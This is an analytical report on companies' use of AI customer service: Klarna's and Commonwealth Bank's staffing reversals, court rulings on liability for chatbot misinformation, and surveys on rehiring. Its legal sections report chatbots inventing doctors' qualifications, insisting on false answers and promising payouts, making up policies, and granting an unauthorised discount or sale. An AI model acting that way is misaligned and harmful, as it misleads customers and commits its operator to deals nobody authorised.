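Klarna cut its staff in 2022, by around 800 people according to Siemiatkowski. He told CBS News that the reason was a change in investor sentiment and that none of them were customer service agents. He first tried ChatGPT in November of that year, and Klarna's chatbot came more than a year later. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* makes clear in its headline that the layoffs and the 700 agent-equivalents are unconnected. However, some accounts claim that Klarna dismissed 700 people and replaced them with a chatbot. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, for example, states that the company laid off around 700 employees in 2022 to make way for AI.

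The chatbot took over work from agents employed by outside support firms. Siemiatkowski said in 2024 that, as far as he knew, none of these agents had lost their jobs, because the firms had many other clients. By 2026 he was saying that nobody had lost their job, without adding "as far as I know". The firms would know better than he would. Investors expected the technology to hurt the industry, and shares in the call centre company Teleperformance fell sharply after Klarna's announcement.

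In May 2025, Klarna had two people in a pilot scheme, and thousands of outsourced agents had continued to answer its customers throughout. Many accounts nevertheless claim that it had to hire back people it had fired. Futurism wrote that the company had started "scrambling to hire back" full-time workers and contractors that month, and CX Dive's report on the pilot also said Klarna had laid off workers when it adopted AI.

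Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to figures Banking Dive took from the company's share prospectus. In the prospectus, Klarna attributes the fall to a decision to reduce headcount and use AI to become more efficient. The figures cover employees in all departments and exclude outsourced agents, so they can't show how many support jobs the chatbot replaced.

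Some evidence suggests that Klarna needed more people in customer service than the pilot provided. In September 2025, *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) reported that the company had moved staff from its marketing, engineering and legal teams into support. The report relied on Business Insider, which cited three Klarna employees. Klarna may have had other reasons for moving staff, but the move is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had left its support department with too little to do.

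### Savings and costs up to late 2026

Klarna continued to report larger savings after the interview. In November 2025, two months after Fisher's report, Siemiatkowski told investors that the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved around $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Those figures were 22% and 50% higher than at launch, so the savings per full-time agent's work rose from about $57,000 to about $70,000. The AI may have taken on more expensive work, or the $60 million may cover more than one year.

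Klarna's accounts show its actual spending, but only for customer service and operations combined. Fintech Takes, a newsletter that examined the prospectus, found that this cost was $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. It fell by $47 million in the year before Klarna launched the chatbot and by $37 million in the launch year.

The larger fall cannot have come from the chatbot, although the AI assistant for dispute staff was already in use and may have contributed. The smaller fall doesn't disprove the $40 million estimate, because Klarna calculated that against its 2024 budget, not its 2023 spending. A growing company might have spent more without the chatbot. This also makes the savings hard to check, because outsiders can see the actual cost but not what it would otherwise have been.

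Since then, the cost has risen again. Klarna (2025) reported $53 million for the third quarter of 2025, up 20% from $44 million a year earlier, while the value of purchases made through Klarna grew by 23%. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported $58 million, up 14% from $51 million, while purchases grew by 18%.

Service and operations have therefore become slightly cheaper relative to the company's size. The accounts don't separate the costs of the chatbot, the outsourced agents and the new freelance agents, so they don't show whether the return to human service has made support more expensive. Fisher pointed out that Klarna may also save money by bringing the agents in-house, so quality may not be its only reason for doing so.

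### Did customers get worse service?

In 20VC's *Klarna CEO* (2026), a podcast episode of 16 February 2026, Siemiatkowski again said that Klarna had focused too much on cost, according to CX Dive. He also said that satisfaction with the agents Klarna had recruited itself was "through the roof", but CX Dive's report gives no score. Klarna had selected these agents from enthusiastic customers, so the result might not hold if it replaced several thousand outsourced agents in the same way.

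By then he was describing human service as a "VIP experience" and AI as the cheap service for everyone. Semafor had reported in 2025 that he expected some customers to pay extra for a person. He also said that Klarna should offer human contact to everyone who wants it. But if the company started charging for it, customers with difficult problems and little money could be worse off than in 2024, when the company promised in its release that anyone who preferred a live agent could have one.

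Klarna's later results don't show how customer service has changed. In February, Klarna (2026) reported that headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 and operating expenses by 8%, but gave no figures for customer satisfaction or solved problems. The second-quarter release has none either. Klarna's (2026) financial highlights of 17 November cover sales, profit, credit losses and the number of customers and merchants. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026), published the same day, announces a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage, which is a different product from the 2024 chatbot despite the similar name.

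Outside accounts of unhappy customers add little evidence. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive in 2025 that customers had increasingly complained about impersonal service and limited access to people. Tech.co also mentioned reports of dissatisfaction. Neither gave numbers for Klarna, and a company with around 100 million customers will always get some complaints.

The chatbot could have met its targets while service got worse, because Klarna compared it with human agents instead of holding it to a fixed standard. If customers had rated both at 4.2 out of 5 in 2024 and at 3.8 a year later, Klarna could truthfully have reported in both years that the chatbot was on par with people. If outsourcing had lowered the quality of human support, as Siemiatkowski's remarks suggest, the chatbot could have matched it more easily. His test of whether the AI made fewer mistakes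 than people has the same problem, because it is also a comparison with human agents.

Klarna's figures are therefore compatible with a decline in service, but they don't prove one. The main evidence of a decline is the chief executive's own statement, made when he had commercial reasons to present AI as a success. It is not known how many customers were affected, or whether the problem lay with the chatbot, the outsourced agents or the transfer between them. Data on repeat inquiries for each channel, starting before the launch, would partly answer these questions. Klarna must have had at least some of this data in February 2024 to calculate a 25% drop in repeat inquiries.

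## Why did Commonwealth Bank withdraw job cuts it had tied to a voice bot?

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. In late July it said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs as a result. Employees, however, reported that calls were rising. On 21 August the bank apologised and kept the jobs. It admitted it had assessed its need for staff badly, but didn't say the bot had failed.

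### From the launch to the apology

According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist. A bank spokesperson also mentioned "automating simple queries", so the bot apparently handled some calls itself. Many later reports call it a chatbot, so readers may confuse it with Hey CommBank, a text chatbot the bank had been testing since late 2024.

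The job cuts became public on 28 July through the Finance Sector Union's notice to members, *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*. The union wrote that the bank was cutting 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot. The others included messaging specialists, a job that the bank's staff in India also did. Reuters (2025) reported the next day that the bank had confirmed 45 cuts. The bank told iTnews that it would look for other positions for the affected staff and had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail division.

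Union members who worked on the phones disputed the bank's reasoning. They said call volumes were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call numbers. In early August, the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace relations tribunal.

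The bank withdrew the cuts four days before the next hearing, which was due on 25 August. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, calls the intervening three weeks a "review". The 45 employees could stay in their jobs, move to another position at the bank or leave with a payment. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years, chose not to return. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, she had helped test a chatbot's responses before losing her job, and said she had "inadvertently" been training her replacement.

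### Three separate claims

A voice bot can take 2,000 calls a week while total calls still rise, if customers make several thousand more. Press accounts often merge three separate claims: that the bot took some calls, that total calls fell, and that the bank no longer needed 45 of its staff. The Market Online, for example, wrote that the bank had expected the bot to cut weekly calls by 2,000 but that "the opposite happened", which treats the rise in calls as proof that the bot had no effect.

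The bank's contact centre received about 50,000 phone calls a day, according to Microsoft, which supplies some of its software. That is 350,000 a week if the figure applies to all seven days. Information Age reported that the centre had 2,400 staff, so each person would handle an average of about 146 calls a week. The example below uses these figures and an invented 2% rise in customers' calls, because neither the bank nor the union published the actual increase.

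| Per week | Before the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from customers | 350,000 | 357,000 |
| Calls the bot handles alone | 0 | 2,000 |
| Calls that reach staff | 350,000 | 355,000 |
| Staff needed at 146 calls each | 2,400 | 2,434 |

In this example, the bank could truthfully report that the bot had taken 2,000 calls while staff were answering more calls than before. The bank would need 34 more people, so cutting 45 jobs would leave it 79 short. The bot would still be useful, since the bank would need 48 more people without it.

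The word "reduced" may have hidden this difference. A bot can reduce the number of calls staff take compared with last month, or compared with what they would have taken without it. Counting the calls the bot completed measures the second kind of reduction, which doesn't show whether staff are taking fewer calls than before. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank told the union its AI was reducing call volumes for human workers, but not how the bank calculated this.

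The bank's reduction of 2,000 calls a week was also small relative to the total. It was about 0.6% of 350,000 weekly calls, or 0.8% if the contact centre received its 50,000 calls a day on only five days a week. A larger increase in demand would have cancelled the reduction. The bot may have handled a larger share of the calls on its own line, but that line's volume is unknown.

Even if total calls had fallen by 2,000 a week, the bank might still have needed all 45 people. At the average workload, that many calls is work for about 14 people, or 19 on the five-day assumption. The bank may also have expected savings from shorter calls, because a bot can ask callers what they want before passing them on. To account for the rest of the 45 jobs, the bot would have had to save staff a little over 1% of their time, or about four or five seconds on a six-minute call. That is plausible, but if the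 bot took the quickest questions, the average remaining call could instead have become a few seconds longer.

The bot could have caused some of the additional calls. If 1% of callers had phoned again because the bot sent them to the wrong team, they would have added 3,500 calls a week, more than the bot was said to remove. Customers calling back after a failed first attempt have added work at other call centres, but the union's evidence doesn't show that this happened here. Its members noticed that calls rose after the bank introduced the bot, and calls can rise for many unrelated reasons.

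### What the bank admitted

In a short statement quoted by HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* and several other outlets, the bank said its initial assessment that it did not require the 45 roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and that because of this error "the roles were not redundant". It added that it should have been more thorough and was reviewing its internal processes.

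Under Australian employment law, a job is redundant only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do it. The bank therefore withdrew its claim that the 45 jobs were redundant, but did not mention the bot's performance or the number of calls in its statement. It has not publicly withdrawn the claim that the bot took 2,000 calls a week.

Other reports add that the bank accepted that the workload had grown. Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises an Australian Financial Review article, says the bank conceded this after the union went to the tribunal. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites the same newspaper as reporting that the bank conceded calls had risen. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue over several months.

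If the union reported this correctly, the bank mainly made a forecasting mistake. Managers knew that calls were increasing, or at least thought it possible, but they expected a temporary increase, which overtime can cover, rather than a lasting one, which requires permanent staff. They had little time to tell the difference, because the bot had been in use for two months at most when the bank announced the cuts.

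Public pressure may also have influenced the decision. The reversal came in the same week as a government meeting on economic reform, where AI regulation was under discussion. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, had been due to attend. Keeping 45 jobs was also cheap for a bank that had just reported a record annual profit of A$10.25 billion, according to Chalmers (2025), in *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'*. But the bank could have kept the jobs without calling its own assessment wrong, so the admission is reasonable evidence that the staffing calculation was faulty.

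The bank's withdrawal of the job cuts is not evidence that the bot worked badly. Gizmodo's *Bank Fires Workers in Favor of AI Chatbot, Rehires Them* also calls the chatbot "terrible at the job" in the rest of its headline, but the bank never said that. The word "rehires" is misleading too, since the bank offered to let the employees stay in their current roles.

The effect on customers is unknown. The union's secretary, Julia Angrisano, warned in July that the bank could not replace frontline staff with a bot and "expect the same service for customers", according to Cyber Daily's *CBA cuts at least 45 jobs to make room for AI*. The union's later evidence was about workloads, and neither side gave figures for waiting times, abandoned calls, repeat contacts or complaints. Overtime might mean that customers were waiting longer, or it might have prevented longer waits. The bank had earlier credited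 AI with cutting call centre waits by 40%, according to American Banker, but it attributed the cut to its messaging app, not the voice bot.

### Where the figures came from

The figure of 2,000 calls came from the bank, but it reached the press largely through the union. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* took it from a union statement. The union had a reason to quote a precise claim it believed was false. Its own members reported rising calls but gave no numbers.

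| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The bot went live in June 2025 | The union |
| The bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week | The bank, as quoted by the union |
| The bank planned to cut 45 roles because of the bot | The union and the bank |
| The bank planned to cut 90 roles in all | The union |
| Calls rose, and the bank used overtime and team leaders to answer them | The union, citing its members |
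| The bank conceded that workloads had increased | The Australian Financial Review |
| The 45 roles were not redundant | The bank |

Weekly counts of customer calls, calls completed by the bot and calls answered by staff, starting a few months before June, would have settled most of the dispute. The bank must have had some data like this to get its figure of 2,000.

### AI and staffing since the reversal

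The bank has continued to automate its customer service. It says in *How CommBank uses AI to protect customers & power innovation* that it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers another channel to those who don't want it. In June 2026 it announced that it would spend A$140 million to link its digital, phone and branch services. Commonwealth Bank's *CommBank invests $140 million to unify customer experience* (2026) says customers will be able to start a task online and finish it by phone or in a branch without explaining everything again. *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* (Willing, 2026) presents the spending as support for people with complicated problems while AI takes over routine ones.

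A month later the bank and Microsoft described a new platform that handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and message. In *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, Tarre (2026) reports that a central AI agent interprets each request and routes it. Simple questions go to a bot, requests that depend on public information go to a system that looks up the bank's current material, and fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure. If a customer's language suggests that they are vulnerable, the platform transfers them to a human specialist with the details of the conversation.

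The bank reported that its messaging channel fully resolved about 84.6% of self-service conversations in May 2026. Neither Tarre nor Microsoft explains whether customers confirmed that their problems were solved, or whether the bank checked for later phone calls. The bank built the platform partly with Copilot Studio, whose figures can include assumed resolutions, but the bank may use a stricter definition. The figure also excludes the phone line. If the contact centre still receives 50,000 calls a day, calls make up about 1.5 million of the two million monthly conversations, and the 84.6% applies to at most about a quarter of the total.

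The bank has also changed how it plans jobs. Neely (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* that the bank has divided every role into tasks and the skills they require, and is spending about A$90 million over three years on its workforce plans. More than 34,000 employees use an AI career platform that shows them related jobs. Neely, a consultant, argues that AI automates tasks rather than whole roles. For example, the voice bot took over sorting callers, but someone still had to answer most of their questions.

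Job cuts have continued elsewhere in the bank. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reported that the bank denied moving those jobs overseas. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported that the union called the technology redundancies "savage". By November, a parliamentary committee was about to question the heads of Australia's four largest banks about AI and offshoring, and The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that observers expected Commonwealth Bank to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. That total covers the whole bank, so it doesn't show how many people still answer its phones. In July, CX Foundation (2026) described the Microsoft platform using a 2025 figure of more than 2,400 agents.

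## Who is liable when a company's chatbot gives a customer wrong information?

Courts have decided only a few such cases, and they have usually held the company liable. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and in May 2026 a German court ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had invented qualifications for its doctors. A Chinese court decided in favour of the company in December 2025, but that case concerned a general-purpose chatbot, not a firm's customer service. These rulings describe one customer's experience in detail but can't show how common it was, whereas Klarna and Commonwealth Bank published figures about their systems and very little about individual customers.

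### The bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel at once "or have already travelled" could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip.

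Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, but Air Canada did not allow applications after travel. On 5 February 2023, after further emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund. Air Canada later said it had provided a $200 goodwill coupon, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

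The decision contains no containment rate, satisfaction score or other metric. But a support system could easily have logged this chat as a success, because Moffatt asked a question, got a clear answer and bought a ticket. The phone call would not have revealed the error either, because Moffatt was asking about the price and had no reason yet to doubt the chatbot. The error came to light only during the refund dispute.

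### How the tribunal decided

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. The customer has to prove five elements on a balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not to be true.

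| Element | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| Untrue or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| Negligence | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not |
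| Damage | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Taken literally, the argument would also have freed Air Canada from responsibility for what its human employees told customers. Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

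The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that its tariff, the contract terms for passengers, ruled out the claim. It described these terms but did not submit a copy, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. He did not decide whether the terms would have protected the airline, so a company that submits its contract might have a stronger defence.

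Moffatt had claimed $880. Rivers awarded $650.88, because taxes and airport charges would also have applied to the reduced fares. The fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, but two addition errors of $10 each reduced the award. With interest and the $125 Moffatt had paid in tribunal fees, Air Canada owed $812.02.

Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put customers in the position they would have been in without the false statement, not to make the statement true. Without the chatbot's answer, Moffatt would not have taken these flights. Rivers instead treated the bereavement fare as the flights' market value and awarded the difference between that and the price paid, which was roughly the discount the chatbot had promised. Another court might have decided that a last-minute flight was worth its full price and awarded less.

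### How much weight the decision can bear

Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind courts, even in British Columbia. In a thread titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* on a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem "rather superficially", though he expected many similar cases to follow. Daly (2024) replied that an employee had represented the airline and that parties before this tribunal generally appear without lawyers. This may explain why Air Canada developed its main argument so little. Barry Allan, another member of the list, wondered whether the airline had borrowed that argument from defamation cases in which courts had held that Google was not responsible for its search results.

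The weakest part of the decision is the finding of negligence. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the tribunal explained so little about why it found Air Canada negligent. Rivers's reasons on this point mostly concern whether customers should have to double-check an answer, which bears more on reliance than on care. In effect, he inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and from the airline's silence about how its chatbot worked. Sookman suggests that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and could have argued that the answer was inaccurate but not negligent. The airline also doesn't seem to have relied on any disclaimer on its website.

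The principle that a business is responsible for what its computers do is much older than chatbots. Sookman cites a US appeal court that in 1972 held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer. He also mentions a later report that Air Canada's chatbot did not use AI at all. This is plausible, because Moffatt asked the chatbot almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released. If so, someone probably wrote the misleading sentence in advance, and other customers who asked about bereavement fares would have received it too. The case would then show little about how courts will treat a language model that makes up a rule.

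### The German clinic

A German court has since considered that question. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about their qualifications by describing them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in aesthetic medicine, and in aesthetic treatments. After each answer, it offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the specialist titles in aesthetic medicine and aesthetic treatments don't exist.

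The association sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify immediately switched the chatbot off, then configured it to answer such questions neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. On 23 April the company admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical mistake. But it refused to pay the association's costs of €260 or to sign a declaration that would have made it pay a penalty if this happened again, so the association went to court.

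Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that it was trained only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claims about the directors. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026. It held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct and that the chatbot was not a third party. The court cited how easily Aesthetify had fixed the chatbot as evidence that the company had enough control over it.

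The legal basis was Germany's law against unfair competition, which bans misleading statements that could lead consumers to decisions they would not otherwise make. The association therefore did not have to prove negligence, or find a patient who had believed the chatbot and lost money. The court added that the result would be the same if a duty of care did matter. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether a doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have tested that question before launch.

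Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges saw no evidence for this. They thought many consumers trusted a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. They did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

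The court prohibited the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awarded the association its €260. The judgment was not yet final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). In *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) writes that Swiss courts would probably reach a similar conclusion under their own unfair competition law.

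### A Chinese court disagrees

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a Hangzhou Internet Court case in which a user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When the user objected, the app insisted that it was right, said that the user would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in that court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan.

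The court dismissed the claim. It held that AI has no legal personality and can't make a binding promise itself, and that the app was not acting as the provider's agent or messenger. It also found that the user could not reasonably rely on such a statement because AI output is so unpredictable. The provider would have been liable only if it had been at fault, and the court found that the provider had used standard methods to improve accuracy and displayed prominent warnings. The user had also not shown any actual loss. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

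| | Moffatt | Hamm | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chatbot | On an airline's website | On a clinic's website | General-purpose app |
| Is the company responsible for the chatbot's statement as its own? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the claimant have to show fault? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the claimant have to show a loss? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it reasonable to trust the answer? | Yes | Yes | No |
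| Result | $812.02 for the customer | Injunction and €260 | Claim dismissed |

Some of this disagreement comes from the type of chatbot. The Hangzhou court stressed that a general-purpose app receives unpredictable questions on every subject, so its provider can't check all the answers. A support chatbot mostly answers questions about rules the company wrote. The same court might therefore be stricter with an airline whose chatbot misstated its refund policy. But Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes more broadly that AI providers are not bound by promises their systems hallucinate, as long as they warn users clearly.

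The courts disagree more directly about the effect of warnings. The Hangzhou provider's notices helped it win, but the Hamm clinic's argument that people already know AI makes errors did not help it. In another German case, a Munich court held Google responsible for false statements about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The court also found a disclaimer insufficient, according to ASIS, and Google said it would appeal.

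The Munich case is about search, and the injured parties were the publishers, not customers whom Google had misinformed. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* notes that the ruling came from preliminary proceedings and covers only specific statements. The ruling still suggests that a disclaimer under a support chatbot may not protect a company in Germany. Moffatt doesn't show whether a disclaimer would protect a company, because the tribunal had none to consider.

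### Unsettled questions in the United States and Britain

In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper said it knew of no similar US ruling as of June. It sees Moffatt and the Hamm judgment as possible signs of a trend towards what is effectively strict liability, where fault need not be proved. That describes the German judgment from Hamm well, but the Canadian tribunal in Moffatt required negligence, although it found negligence on little evidence.

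A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. A company in Air Canada's position could not use that defense in California. It could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the chatbot's answer did not cause it, or that the customer was partly at fault.

Customers may also want a company to keep its chatbot's promise instead of compensating them for relying on it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply the existing rules on how businesses act through agents. Under one of these rules, apparent authority, a company can be bound by a deal its agent had no permission to make, if the company's own behaviour gave the customer good reason to believe the agent had permission. The article cites a Reddit post from February 2026 in which someone sought advice under British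 law after a chat assistant created an 80% discount and a customer used it to place an order of more than £8,000. The post is anonymous and reports no court ruling. If a customer had talked the assistant into such an offer, a court would have to decide how reasonable it was for the customer to believe it. The Hamm court left open a similar question about provoked answers.

### Why small losses rarely reach a court

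Moffatt recovered $650.88 fifteen months after the chat. To get the money, Moffatt had to notice the error, have a screenshot of the answer, write to the airline for months, pay $125 in fees and prepare a case without a lawyer. The tribunal orders the losing side to reimburse the winner's fees, but customers can't be sure they will win.

If a customer has a 70% chance of winning and loses the $125 otherwise, the expected gain from suing over a loss of L dollars is 0.7L − 37.50, before counting the customer's time. For Moffatt's loss this is about $418, which may justify a few evenings of work, but for a loss of $50 it is slightly negative. If a chatbot cost 10,000 customers $50 each, the total harm would be $500,000, yet none of them would have a financial reason to sue.

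Many disputes also end before a ruling. If Moffatt had accepted the $200 coupon, Air Canada could have closed the case for less than a third of the damages it later had to pay. Other errors never become legal disputes. For example, a support bot at the software company Cursor invented a policy, and the company corrected the error on a public forum. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* discusses this episode alongside the court cases. Some customers also presumably believe employees who say the chatbot's answer doesn't count.

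Complaints in China suggest that companies disown their chatbots' answers often enough to worry consumer groups. An article in the newspaper Legal Daily, *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (Zhang, 2026), describes a China Consumers Association report on the first half of 2026. Some companies' chatbots had made specific promises about fees, discounts or returns. After customers relied on these promises to buy something, the companies refused to honour them, claiming that AI answers did not represent their position or had no legal force.

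*我国首个AI客服协同国标9月1日实施* (Zhong, 2026), a report on a new Chinese standard for AI customer service, describes two cases. In one, a chatbot promised a refund to a food delivery rider who had appealed against a fine, but a human agent then said that AI replies were "for reference only". In the other, an AI assistant on a second-hand marketplace sold an item listed at 1,000 yuan for 400 yuan without asking the owner.

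Zhang found more than 4,800 complaints mentioning AI customer service on one complaints website. Nobody has verified them all, and many are about trouble reaching a person rather than false answers, so they don't give an error rate. But they suggest that the few court rulings are a poor guide to how often chatbots misinform people.

Wu Yansong, who helped draft the Chinese standard, says companies must answer for what their AI tells customers. The standard took effect on 1 September 2026, but it is only a recommendation and can't itself be the basis for a penalty. Wu expects that regulators and courts may use it as a reference when they judge a company's service.

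Consumer associations can take on cases that are too small for individuals. In Hamm, a single warning letter got the chatbot switched off before any patient had to prove a loss. This protects future customers, but it doesn't compensate anyone the chatbot has already misled, and the association first has to find the false answer. Companies can find such answers more easily because they have the transcripts. Gou Bocheng, a lawyer interviewed by Zhang, advises them to test their chatbots against their real policies before launch. He also recommends judging support departments on customers' experience, not only on the "AI interception rate", a measure much like containment.

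## How common are reversals, and what do the surveys count?

Reversals seem to be uncommon in customer service. In the summer of 2026, 7% of customer service leaders told the research firm Gartner that their organisations had rehired people after earlier cuts. Much higher figures circulate, including "half of companies", but some are forecasts, some count only employers that had already cut jobs, and most cover all kinds of work, not just customer service. The surveys also measure staffing, so they miss companies that served customers badly without changing the number of agents.

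### Forecasts reported as results

Gartner (2025) predicted in June that half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. The announcement included a poll of 163 service leaders, 95% of whom planned to keep human agents. But a company can keep some agents and still cut most of them, so the poll didn't show that anyone had dropped a plan. TechSpot's headline, *Half of companies planning to replace customer service with AI are reversing course*, presented the forecast as already happening.

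In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. In October, Gartner (2026) forecast that employers in all fields would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI by 2029. Forrester, another research firm, expected employers to quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they blamed on AI.

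These predictions count different things. Suppose ten companies each dismiss 100 people, and five of them later rehire ten each. Half the companies have rehired, but only 5% of the employees have their jobs back. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) combines the Gartner and Forrester forecasts with survey results, under a subheading that attributes the 50% figure to "studies".

### What customer service leaders reported

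Gartner has also run two surveys asking customer service leaders what their organisations had done. Its announcements summarise the questions without quoting them. In autumn 2025, 20% of 321 leaders said they had reduced the number of agents because of AI, and 55% said staffing was stable while they served more customers (Gartner, 2025). The following April, Gartner (2026) reported 31% for the same group because it counted leaders who were planning layoffs as well as those who had carried them out.

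The second survey covered 275 leaders in July and August 2026, according to *Bien que l'on s'attende à ce que l'IA entraîne une réduction*, a French news report. Of these leaders, 21% had cut agents because of AI, almost the same share as the year before. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that their organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over 18 months. If these organisations were about the same size as the others, they removed roughly 3.5% of all agents at the surveyed organisations. More leaders reported a hiring freeze (45%) than forced reductions (20%).

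About 19 organisations (7%) had rehired, and about 30 more (11%) planned to within 18 months. If all 19 had cut staff because of AI, a third of the 58 organisations that made such cuts had at least partly reversed them. The true share may be lower, since Gartner's summary refers to "previous reductions" without limiting them to AI. The sample is also small, so even if Gartner chose the organisations at random, the margin of error on that third would be about 12 percentage points either way.

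Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, sees these results as early support for the prediction that half will rehire. The prediction could still come true if most of the planned rehiring goes ahead and makes up for cuts linked to AI. But the survey counts a company that dismissed 50 agents and rehired two the same as one that rehired all 50.

### Employers in other fields

Many of the higher figures come from companies that sell services connected with hiring or dismissing people. Robert Half, a staffing firm, publishes its US results in *Navigating the AI era*, and Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* covers its Canadian survey. Careerminds, which helps dismissed employees find new work, published *AI-led layoffs* (2026). SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes a survey of workers about being asked back, conducted by SHL, which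 sells tests for assessing employees.

| Survey | Who answered | Result | Customer service separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2026 | 275 customer service leaders | 7% of all respondents had rehired after earlier cuts | Yes |
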